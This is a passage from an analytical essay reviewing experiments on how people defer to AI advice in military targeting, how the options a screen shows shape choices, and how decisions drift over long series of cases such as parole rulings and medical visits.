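| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) | 229 of 516 (44.4%) |

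The first row makes errors look rare because about half of the rounds it counts are ones in which the AI was right. The second row better measures how often wrong advice misled people, and it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It probably still understates the effect, because it seems to include rounds in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the advice only confirmed it.

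Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice, and that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The counts do not support this well. The 516 rounds are about the total that 236 cadets would have had with AI advice at the easier level, so they must include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

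As a rough correction, if the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, it gave correct advice 258 times. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in the practice rounds, that advice would have matched their answers about 199 times and contradicted them about 59 times. They would have rejected it in about 30 of those 59 cases. The same calculation with the public's practice score of 52 percent gives about 300 rejections out of 380. On these estimates, the cadets were better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice. The exact figures are uncertain because the timed rounds may have been harder than practice.

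The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues attribute it to military education and training with AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were all at an American academy, whereas the public came from nine countries. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into common use. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap.

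Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two, which suggests that the cadets had better judgement in this respect. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference in either group. If officers respond to evidence of testing, a targeting screen should show test results for the kind of target and terrain at hand, since software that does well on trucks in a desert may do badly under trees.

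### A replica of a targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky recreated the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from an intelligence officer than when it came from the system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

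According to Shereshevsky, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The abstract, which Schneier on Security reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the weaker claim that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

This experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes, because the sample was large and military and the screen was realistic. But comparing human and machine sources doesn't show how good the soldiers' decisions were. If soldiers approved 70 percent of weak proposals from analysts and 55 percent of equally weak proposals from software, they would trust the software less but still approve more than half of its weak proposals. A lower approval rate for software also isn't necessarily algorithm aversion, because soldiers who think analysts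 catch errors that the software misses have a reason to treat the two differently.

Closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement either. More detail may have helped soldiers recognise good machine proposals, or it may have made them more willing to approve bad ones too. In the ship game that Patton's team ran, explanations raised players' trust in the software's highlight but did not help them choose better when to follow it. Experiments on explanations therefore need to include some proposals that a careful reader should reject, so that researchers can see whether more detail also raises approval of those.

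### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. He used a *conjoint experiment*, in which each participant rates several imaginary cases whose features vary at random, to estimate each feature's effect. The officers read about a large war against a strong enemy in which the U.S. Army used a new AI technology. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose and precision, the degree of human control, the civilian casualties and the rules that governed the technology.

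On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was about 0.07 higher for intelligence collection than for strikes. Officers also trusted AI more when humans kept some control and when international rules governed its use. The preference for human control and for uses other than strikes fits the caution of the Israeli soldiers.

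Lushenko asked about trust in AI for strategic decisions, though, and the trust people report can differ from how they behave. An officer may sincerely prefer human control and still accept the software's label on the twelfth truck of a shift. The West Point cadets, for example, were less likely than the public to agree that AI is more accurate than people, but they accepted correct advice from it more often, if the rough correction above is right.

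### Why the results point both ways

Legal scholars including Dorsey and Bo warn that cognitive bias and speed can distort human oversight of targeting. Shereshevsky replies that much of the legal and ethical literature assumes automation bias without evidence and overlooks research showing people are often reluctant to rely on machines when stakes are high. Reported approval times in war and Holbrook's experiments complicate his case. But much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

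Shereshevsky's team asked whether soldiers trusted software less than they trusted analysts, while Holbrook's team asked how often people deferred to software. An officer can trust software less than analysts and still rely on it too much. This would be true of an officer who deferred to analysts in 80 percent of disagreements and to software in 65 percent, when both were right only half the time.

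Higher stakes may also widen the gap between human and machine sources without making people distrust machines more. Suppose a recommendation from an analyst leaves an officer 85 percent sure that a truck is a launcher, while the same recommendation from software leaves the officer 75 percent sure. If few civilians are nearby and the officer requires 60 percent, either recommendation is enough for a strike. If there is a clinic next to the truck and the officer requires 80 percent, only the analyst's is enough. The officer distrusts the software equally in both cases, but the distrust changes only the second decision. This could explain why the gap was largest at high collateral damage. It could also explain why added detail closed the gap, if the detail made the officer more than 80 percent sure when the recommendation came from software.

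The drone task had a much lower threshold for acting. The researchers had told participants that sparing an enemy would also kill civilians, so neither choice was safe and being even slightly surer of one answer was reason to act on it. A small push from the robot could therefore reverse the decision. Real officers can also keep watching, and those who do so after disagreeing with the software are neither obeying nor ignoring its advice.

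The direction of the advice also mattered, as Holbrook's participants were more willing to drop an "enemy" identification than a "civilian" one. By the published estimates, the odds of reversing the decision implied by the first answer, to fire or to hold fire, were more than twice as high when that answer had been "enemy". It was therefore easier for the robot's advice to turn people against a strike than toward one. Targeting software mostly proposes strikes, which is the direction people resisted more. Even so, many participants fired on sites they had first identified as civilian.

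The experiments also differed in whether people could check the advice. Holbrook's participants had only their fading memory of a symbol, since the photograph on the screen no longer showed it. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide. In the Australian experiment by Dobos and colleagues, cadets watched the person on video, and AI labels made no significant difference. People resisted the machine's advice more when they had their own evidence to compare it with. This fits the drone task, where people who rated themselves more confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it.

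Committing to an answer first does not guarantee independence from the AI's advice. Fogliato's radiologists, who judged first and kept the X-ray in front of them, rarely changed their answers. The drone participants also judged first, but they reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. An officer who records a judgement after glancing at a blurred image will probably act more like the drone participants, especially if the image disappears when the software's label comes up.

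Background and training may explain some of the remaining differences, but nobody has given civilians and serving officers the same strike proposals at the same time. Military status alone does not determine how people respond to machine advice, since the cadets in the aircraft task, the cadets in the video task and the Israeli personnel each responded differently.

### What the researchers varied

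All these experiments measure *deference*, the extent to which people adopt someone else's judgement. They reveal much less about how the arrangement of a screen affects a choice:

| Task | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Whether the robot agreed, and how humanlike it was | Reversed answers, missiles fired |
| Aircraft identification | Human or AI adviser, how well tested, right or wrong | Changed answers |
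| Replica targeting system | Human or AI source, amount of detail | Strike approvals |
| Officer survey | Nine features of an AI technology | Stated trust |
| Battlefield video | Labels that were right, wrong or missing | Correct decisions to shoot or not |

None of these experiments tested a ranked queue, a pre-selected answer or a veto deadline, or removed an option from some participants' screens to see what they would do without it. Participants in the drone and aircraft tasks saw one case at a time and had to answer every one, so even a perfect score would not show whether an officer would open the 30th case in a queue.

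The descriptions "from an analyst" and "from an algorithm" give the officer different information about how the conclusion was reached, so the source of the advice is not purely a matter of framing. It can become a frame when both descriptions are true. If software detects the truck and an analyst confirms the label, the screen could present the nomination as "detected by AI" or as "confirmed by an analyst". The Israeli results suggest that the second wording might lead to more approvals of the same strike. Always showing both facts would avoid the problem, provided that the analyst had really examined the evidence.

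Holbrook's second experiment comes closest to testing presentation alone. Participants received equally worthless advice from a talking humanoid robot, a talking machine with cameras, or a text box. When the advice contradicted their answers, they reversed 68 percent of them with the humanoid, 69 percent with the talking machine and 65 percent with the text box, a difference of four points at most. Whether the robot agreed or disagreed changed the reversal rate by about 65 points, so in this task the content of the advice mattered far more than how the machine looked or sounded. This result gives no reason to expect a ranking or a default to have as little effect, because a ranking determines which cases people examine and a default determines what happens if they do nothing.

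The replica system would be a good place to test these features. Researchers could show soldiers the same nominations with "approve" ticked or nothing ticked, in two different orders, and with or without a button for further surveillance. If 2,015 soldiers each decided one case and approved about half of the cases overall, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a six-point effect of any one feature. The difference would have to be about 12 points to detect that a ticked box had more influence on proposals from software than on proposals from analysts. Having each soldier judge several cases would make the estimates more precise, and would be necessary for testing order.

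## Experiments on limited sets of options

A button for further surveillance is one of several things that a targeting screen can leave out. An officer who comes across the truck without software has to decide what to do about it, and a strike is only one answer. Software that outputs only targets and weapons has settled part of that question in advance. The officer sees the truck in a row with three aircraft that could hit it, and the remaining decision is which to strike and with what. Other responses may not appear:

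| Response | What it would take for the truck |
|---|---|
| Wait | A time at which the nomination comes back |
| Observe longer | A drone or another source that can stay on it |
| Warn | A way to reach people nearby, and time for them to leave |
| Capture | A ground team within reach |
| Use a non-lethal means | Jamming its communications or blocking the road |
| Do nothing | Someone who accepts the risk that it is a launcher |

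Responses such as waiting or warning civilians tend to drop out of the list because they are hard to score. Software can compare aircraft by time, distance and fuel, but it has no similar figures for waiting. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, so a list without warnings can omit a legal duty. A "reject" button lets the operator do nothing, but it does not restore the other missing options.

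The officer may still have the authority to phone for a drone, so leaving an option off the screen matters most if people forget options they aren't shown.

### Car mechanics and missing branches

The classic evidence comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, which engineers use to assess such things as nuclear reactors. The researchers drew one for a car that will not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree and others saw one with three branches missing. Anyone who allowed for the gap should have moved the missing share into "other". The three researchers give the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980):

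| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share if they had allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starter, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | Starter, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

Students who saw the full tree gave "other" 8 percent, and mechanics gave it 6 percent. Compared with these baselines, students who saw a shortened tree moved only 16 to 28 percent of the missing branches' share into "other", while mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved 41 percent. The rest went to the remaining branches. For example, students' estimate for the battery rose from 26 to 43 percent. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

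Part of the students' error may be reasonable. The instructions described the listed branches as the "major" causes, so a student who knew little about cars could infer that anything missing was minor. This explanation is much less plausible for mechanics, who know that ignitions fail. The "correct" figures are also only the estimates of people who saw the full tree, so the experiment shows that the display changed people's answers, but not which answers were more accurate. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirms that knowledge of the field reduces the bias but does not remove it.

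Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), published by the CIA, applies the finding to intelligence. Heuer expects analysts to do worse than the mechanics, because a gap in intelligence is harder to notice than a missing part of a car. He advises them to list what they do not know and to start from a full set of hypotheses. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, for example, the intelligence community had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see signs of a test if India were hiding it.

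The participants in all of these experiments were judging what was true, not choosing what to do. The closest parallel is a screen that offers only "launcher" and "milk tanker" as possible identities for the truck, which will probably make both seem likelier than they are. It is plausible that an officer with three aircraft on the screen will also underrate the chance that the best response is something else, but the experiments do not test this.

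### Postponing a choice, and decoys

*Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) examines what happens when people may decline every item on offer. In one study, 190 students imagined shopping for products such as laptops and answering machines. They could choose an item, collect more information or look for alternatives. Some saw one attractive item, and others also saw a second of about equal appeal. The share who postponed the purchase rose by 12 percent when there was a second item. Whether the two items differed on two features or four had no significant effect. From this and six other studies, Dhar concludes that people put off choosing when no option is clearly better than the others.

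An officer might similarly put off a strike because two aircraft suit it equally well, which is a poor reason for restraint. If the second aircraft were obviously unsuitable, the first would look clearly better, and the officer could be more willing to strike even though the truck and the people near it were the same.

Time pressure may also make people less likely to postpone a choice. Dhar and Nowlis, in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, argue that hurried people rely more on rules that do not weigh one feature against another. Such rules make choosing easier, and people are less likely to postpone an easy choice. Retailers have an interest in reducing postponement because, according to *Choosing to Choose*, sellers often care more that customers buy something than which item they buy. A headquarters that counts strikes could also have an interest in reducing postponement.

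An inferior option can also change which of the others people choose. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this *attraction effect* in 1982. Suppose aircraft 2 can reach the truck in 5 minutes with a large bomb and aircraft 3 can reach it in 12 minutes with a small one. Aircraft 4 carries the same large bomb as aircraft 2 but takes 7 minutes, so nobody should pick it. Including aircraft 4 still makes aircraft 2 look good by comparison, and more people may choose aircraft 2 over aircraft 3.

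The effect has not held up well outside its original format. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when numbers described every feature of a product, but typically not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also failed to produce it in most of their many attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on people noticing that one option is plainly worse than another and having no strong preference beforehand.

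For targeting screens, the experiments that failed to find the effect are as informative as those that found it. The effect appeared in displays like a table of aircraft listing minutes, kilometres and fuel. It is less likely to influence an officer who chooses while looking at the clinic next to the truck. Nobody seems to have tested either case with officers.

### People who did better with fewer choices

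*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives a strong reason to limit the options a designer shows, although the experiments so far suggest showing as many as possible. In the study, 2,751 online participants identified objects in 1,200 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as "truck", "bear" and "oven". People working alone were right 76 percent of the time, and an image classifier was right 85 percent. The software narrowed the 16 categories to a shorter list instead of showing the classifier's answer. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and name any category.

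Participants did better with the strict version, which confined them to the list, at every competitive setting of the software. When the list lacked the right answer, people who were free to leave it could still find that answer. But this was consistently less common than people getting it wrong when the list held the right answer. That second count seems to include people who picked a wrong answer from the list, whom the strict version would not have helped, so the direct comparison between the versions is better evidence.

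*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of actions. In its experiment, 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the software let the player choose only among tiles whose scores were close to the best. The other tiles were faded but still visible. A single setting controlled how much choice the player had, from only the AI's top choice to every burning tile.

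At the best setting, players scored 29.65 percent better than those who could choose any tile and 2.31 percent better than the AI playing alone. The score counts lost tiles, so the larger figure means roughly 30 percent less forest burned. The advantage over the AI is less certain than the one over unaided players, because the researchers picked the best of dozens of settings after seeing how each one did, which tends to overstate the best setting's performance. They describe the task as a toy and say that high-stakes uses would need to account for safety.

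The fault trees and these experiments are compatible. The shortened trees lacked branches that accounted for a large share of failures, while the software removed answers that were probably wrong. Confinement helps when

chance that the set contains the right answer × chance of picking it from the set > chance of being right unaided

Suppose a person is right 76 percent of the time alone and 90 percent of the time when choosing from a short list that contains the answer. If the list contains the answer in 95 percent of cases, the person's accuracy rises to about 86 percent. If it contains the answer in only 80 percent of cases, accuracy falls to 72 percent.

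Now suppose that the best response is to strike in 20 of the 40 nominations, do nothing in nine, and keep watching, warn or capture in the other 11. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" includes the best response in 29 cases, so even a careful officer can choose it no more than 73 percent of the time.

### How a set gets its guarantee

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did not have to guess how often their lists would contain the right answer. They used *conformal prediction*, a method for building sets that include it with a chosen probability. For vehicles, it would work like this:

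1. Collect vehicles that the classifier has not trained on and whose true type is known, say 99 of them.
2. Give each vehicle a score for how badly the classifier did: 1 minus the probability it gave to the true type. A launcher that the classifier thought 70 percent likely to be a launcher scores 0.30.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90 percent guarantee, take the 90th of the 99. Suppose it is 0.85.
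4. For a new vehicle, keep every type whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every type that the classifier considers at least 15 percent likely.

If the classifier gives the truck a 48 percent chance of being a launcher, 31 percent of being a milk tanker, 13 percent of being a cement mixer and 8 percent of being a farm lorry, the officer gets two options, "launcher" and "milk tanker".

The guarantee holds because, if the new vehicle comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its true type is equally likely to take any of 100 places among theirs. In 90 of those places the score is no higher than the threshold, so the true type is in the set. The guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, but the sets will be larger. With only 99 known vehicles, the share of sets that contain the true type could easily be three percentage points above or below 90% for one particular threshold.

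Designers can set the share of lists that contain the right answer higher or lower than 90 percent. With a higher share, people confined to the list are less often forced into a wrong answer, but the lists are longer and harder to choose from. Except on easy photographs, participants were more accurate with shorter lists, as long as the right answer was among the options. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found the best setting by trying different ones on people. To find it faster, they assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it.

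The guarantee holds on average across all vehicles, not for each type. If ten vehicles in 1,000 are launchers, the software could leave "launcher" off the list for all ten and still meet a 90 percent guarantee by being right about the other 990. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which stops being true if an enemy starts hiding launchers under milk-tanker panels. It fails too if analysts mislabelled some of the 99 vehicles, because it assumes the known answers are correct.

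### Why the guarantee does not cover holding fire

The truck either is or isn't a launcher, even if nobody ever finds out, but whether to strike, watch, warn or leave alone has no true answer of this kind for a team to record for 99 past cases. If an officer held fire and nothing happened, the truck may have been a milk tanker, or a launcher that fired a week later from another valley. Nobody can see what would have followed from the other choice. Even with all the facts, two careful officers who weigh civilian harm differently could disagree without either being mistaken.

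A developer could use commanders' past decisions as the right answers. The set would then predict what similar commanders would have done, and would include their choice nine times in ten. If the records contain only approved strikes, the set can never include "wait".

The fire game uses a score instead of right answers, which works because every move is of the same kind. Players decide which fire to put out, never whether to put one out, and water on a burning tile harms nobody. The experiment supports narrowing the choice among aircraft once someone has decided to strike, a job similar to the one Cummings and Guerlain gave software for the Navy's missiles. It does not support leaving out the choice not to strike.

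### Lawful targets in bulk

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that a strike-only list could reduce restraint even if every target on it were lawful. The law of war forbids some attacks and permits others but does not oblige anyone to attack a lawful target. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not attack them all. Software removes much of that last obstacle. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. A force can then come closer to attacking everything the law allows, causing more destruction without breaking the law.

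At 50 a day, the software produces about 18,000 targets a year. If commanders decline four in ten lawful targets under either system, they would approve 60 strikes a year from the human process and about 11,000 from the software. Each commander would be as selective as before, so a study of individual decisions would find no loss of restraint.

The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky presents it as such. One objection is that a longer list can also make restraint easier. A force with bombs for 100 strikes and 18,000 lawful targets could choose the 100 that endanger the fewest civilians, which a force with only 100 targets cannot do. The effect of a longer list depends on whether munitions or targets are in short supply, and on how the list is sorted. Shereshevsky also leaves open whether destruction in bitter urban wars would be much lower without the software, since states might still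 strike as widely as their staffs could manage.

*Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Opinio Juris, 2023) makes a related moral argument about Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets. It says that keeping humans in the process is little comfort, because what matters is a commitment to decency and restraint, including a refusal to define targetable enemies too broadly. On that view, an officer who works through a list conscientiously may still lack restraint if the list was too broad.

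Shany and Shereshevsky explore several remedies, including a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal when expected civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or permit these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rule could encourage an enemy to place more of its forces among civilians.

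### Keeping other responses on the screen

Designers can also change the list itself, most simply by adding a button marked "other action". That would probably do little, because in the fault-tree experiments even mechanics moved less than half of the missing branches' share into "other". It is safer to name each response and describe it in as much detail as a strike, for example by showing which drone could watch the truck and for how long, or how soon a ground team could arrive. If a response is unavailable, the screen could fade it, as the fire game faded the tiles that players could not select, and give the reason. An officer who reads "capture: no team within three hours" knows that someone considered capture, and may know of a team that the database lacks.

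Adding these options may help even when officers rarely choose them. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that the option to choose nothing can matter even if no one selects it. An officer who can turn down every strike has to ask whether any of them is good enough, not just which is best.

The timing of the option to decline may matter too. Dhar and Nowlis (2004), in *To buy or not to buy*, distinguish between listing "none of these" beside the products and asking people whether they want to buy before they pick one. A targeting screen could likewise ask "strike, or something else?" before it shows any aircraft. Two equally good aircraft could then not delay that decision, and an unsuitable one could not make a strike look attractive. The two decisions cannot be fully separated, because the expected harm to civilians depends on the weapon. An officer who chooses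 to strike and then finds that only a large bomb is available must be able to return to the first question.

Options also take time and equipment. If an officer marks three of 12 nominations "observe longer", drones have to watch them, and their second review takes three places in a later shift. Some of the trucks will drive off before then. The display should also state the risk of leaving a truck alone, since a label that makes holding fire look safe would bias the officer towards waiting.

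## Records of people deciding long series of cases

Extra options on the screen help only if the officer weighs them as carefully at the twelfth nomination as at the first. Judges, doctors and nurses also decide one case after another, and researchers have searched their records for signs that a case's place in the series changes the outcome. They often call any such change *decision fatigue*, but it could come from at least four different effects:

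| Effect | What happens to an officer reviewing nominations |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | The officer tires and checks the evidence less well |
| Drift to the easy default | The officer increasingly picks whichever answer takes less effort |
| Dependence on the previous case | The last decision changes the next one |
| Adjustment to how often errors occur | Few wrong labels turn up, so the officer looks less hard for them or changes what counts as one |

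It matters which effect is at work, because a break might help a tired officer but probably not one who has stopped expecting errors.

### Parole hearings before and after a meal

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks that split the day into three sessions. They granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

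Danziger and colleagues suggest that as judges tired, they became more likely to refuse prisoners' requests, which left the prisoners' situations unchanged. Refusals also took less time than grants, 5.2 minutes against 7.4, and their written verdicts were about half as long. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the decision, and these resemble an officer's choice to observe a truck for longer.

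The conclusion depends on later cases being no weaker than earlier ones. Danziger's team argued that the order of cases depended mostly on when lawyers arrived, and that judges knew nothing about the next case when they called a break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and replied that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger's team answered that the decline in parole approvals remained after they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but did not report whether it shrank.

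Other critics doubted the size of the effect. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that a fall from 65 to 5 percent is an effect of 1.96 standard deviations, whereas laboratory studies of mental depletion suggest at most 0.25. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, also found the effect surprisingly large.

Glöckner then simulated an unbiased judge who has a rough time limit and avoids starting a long case just before a break. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so the cases that fit into the last minutes are mostly refusals. With five minutes left, the simulated judge could still finish 12 percent of the cases that would end in parole and 46 percent of those that would end in refusal. If 36 percent of all cases merit parole, only about 13 percent of the cases the judge can still finish do. The postponed long case becomes the first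 one after the break, which raises the parole rate there. The simulated curve of parole rates looked much like the real one.

Glöckner's simulated judge needs to know roughly how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that foresight, the rate of favorable rulings fell by only about 15 percent. Even that drop appeared only because he followed the original team in leaving out the last 5 percent of cases in each session and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly.

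Two of the original researchers have since studied 804 newly collected rulings from the same parole setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) report that the parole rate fell from about 60 to 30 percent over a session. After adjusting for case features, they found that each later place in the session lowered the chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points. Prisoners heard later had lawyers less often, but the decline appeared among prisoners with and without one. Late cases took about as long as early ones, which goes against Glöckner's explanation. Dropping the first three or last three cases made the decline smaller but did not remove it. The order of cases probably did affect parole rulings, though much less than the 2011 figures suggest. The records cannot show whether tiredness, hunger or something else was responsible.

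Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that legal writers cite the hungry judges study to justify automated decision aids even though its finding is doubtful. The same caution applies to citing the study to argue that officers need targeting software because people tire.

### Prescriptions and phone calls over a shift

Doctors can often save time by agreeing to an insistent patient's request, whereas parole judges saved time by refusing. According to Fox News, a study of 21,867 visits for respiratory infections found that the chance of an antibiotic prescription rose over a shift and was 26 percent higher in the fourth hour than in the first. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing* (Neprash and Barnett, 2019) examined 678,319 appointments for new pain with 5,603 American doctors. The doctors prescribed opioids in 4.0 percent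 of the first three appointments of the day and 5.3 percent of the 19th to 21st. They also prescribed more when they were running late, so time pressure may explain part of the rise. Their prescribing of ordinary anti-inflammatory drugs hardly changed.

Researchers can fit the idea that tired people drift to the easy option to almost any trend they have already seen, from judges saying no to doctors saying yes. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2 million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 percent of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0 percent at 4 p.m., while emergency referrals rose from 2.3 to 3.0 percent and antibiotic prescribing showed no consistent trend. The researchers interpret both the fall in sick leave and the rise in referrals as consistent with fatigue. But soldiers who wake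 up ill may go to the clinic early, which would produce the same fall in sick leave.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed the predictions and analysis for *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* before they had access to the data, to avoid explaining trends after the fact. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. Calls reach the nurses in a nearly random order, and the morning and afternoon shifts overlap for a few hours in the afternoon, so tired and fresh nurses take calls from the same pool of patients. The morning nurses had been at work for about 6.5 hours and had taken 26 calls, compared with about half an hour and four calls for the afternoon nurses.

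If fatigue caused drift, the morning nurses should have chosen their own most common rating more often and rated callers as more urgent. Their odds of choosing that rating were only 7 percent higher, which is compatible with no difference, and their urgency ratings were almost the same. Ratings just before and just after breaks differed slightly, in the opposite direction from the prediction. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had one.

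The share of calls that nurses rated most urgent rose from 14.8 percent around 8 a.m. to 21.1 percent around midnight, probably because different people call at night. In a cruder analysis of the same records, this rise would have looked like an effect of fatigue.

The result does not rule out a small drift, plausibly as large as a rise from about 48 to 53 percent in how often nurses chose their common rating. Software that guided the nurses through symptoms may also have kept their judgements steady, and a long night in a wartime headquarters could tire people more than a day of phone calls.

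### The influence of the previous case

Even a rested officer may judge a truck differently after approving the one before it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all tended to decide the opposite way from the previous case, for reasons unrelated to merit. The effect was small for the judges, who were 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an asylum seeker if they had approved the previous one, according to PBS's *How gambler's fallacy affects your decision making*.

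The most likely explanation is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that chance produces fewer streaks than it does. If 78 percent of nominations have correct labels and arrive in random order, any five in a row will all be correct about 29 percent of the time. An officer who has just approved five may still feel that an incorrect one is due.

Chen and colleagues found that reversals were stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced decision-makers, when incentives for accuracy were weaker, and when neighbouring cases were similar or close in time. A queue sorted by type or score puts similar trucks next to each other, and the officer reviews them minutes apart, so the sorting could strengthen the effect. The researchers could not rule out another possible cause, contrast, in which an average case looks weak right after a strong one.

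Whether people tend to repeat their last decision or reverse it varies between settings. In the Israeli parole records, judges who had just granted parole were more likely to grant it again, and Meier and colleagues found the same in their newer data. A person reviewing strikes might therefore tend to follow one approval with another.

### When wrong labels are rare

A reviewer also adapts to how often the software is wrong. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers who searched images of cluttered bags for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did. This is the *low-prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a find.

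Radiologists also miss more cancers when fewer of the images show cancer. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare, over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

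For an officer reviewing nominations, the rare item is a wrong label. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are mislabeled and the officer approves all the others. If the officer catches 80 percent of the mislabeled ones, 2 get through. If detection falls to 60 percent, 4 get through, so the number of wrongful strikes doubles. Total approvals rise only from 92 to 94, and a headquarters that watches the approval rate would hardly notice.

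Better software may also do less good than its developers expect. Suppose an update cuts the wrong labels from 10 to 5 per 100, and the officer, who now meets fewer errors, catches 60 percent of them instead of 80. Two wrong labels still get through, as before the update. Rovira's group similarly found in its experiment on choosing targets that wrong advice did more damage when the aid was usually right.

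An automated checker could help the reviewer find rare errors. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett gave people an automated aid for quick judgements, and in some conditions targets were rare. The aid made people better at telling targets from non-targets, but they worked less efficiently with it. Jason McCarley, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that even a sensitive alarm is often wrong when targets are rare. If most of the checker's warnings are false, officers may start to ignore it.

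Scarcity can also have the opposite effect. David Levari and colleagues, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), asked people whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The shift persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it. When threatening faces or clearly unethical research proposals became rare, people likewise widened their idea of what was threatening or unethical.

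The effect on an officer depends on what the officer is looking for. An officer checking for wrong labels may start rejecting nominations that would have passed a month earlier, as obvious mistakes disappear. An officer looking for threats in a sector that has gone quiet may start to see launchers in ambiguous trucks.

When items become rare, people may miss them or widen the category to include other items, and which they do seems to depend partly on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues reported in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021) that people who learned after each answer whether they were right tended to miss rare items, while those without feedback tended to widen the category. Officers who never find out which labels were wrong may therefore be more prone to widening. But the study used simple visual tasks, and nobody has tested the pattern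 on strike reviews.

### Which way a reviewer would lean

Approving is easier with one-tap approval or approval by exception, and holding back is easier when the officer has to justify each strike. The table considers only this effort, not the authority people see in a default:

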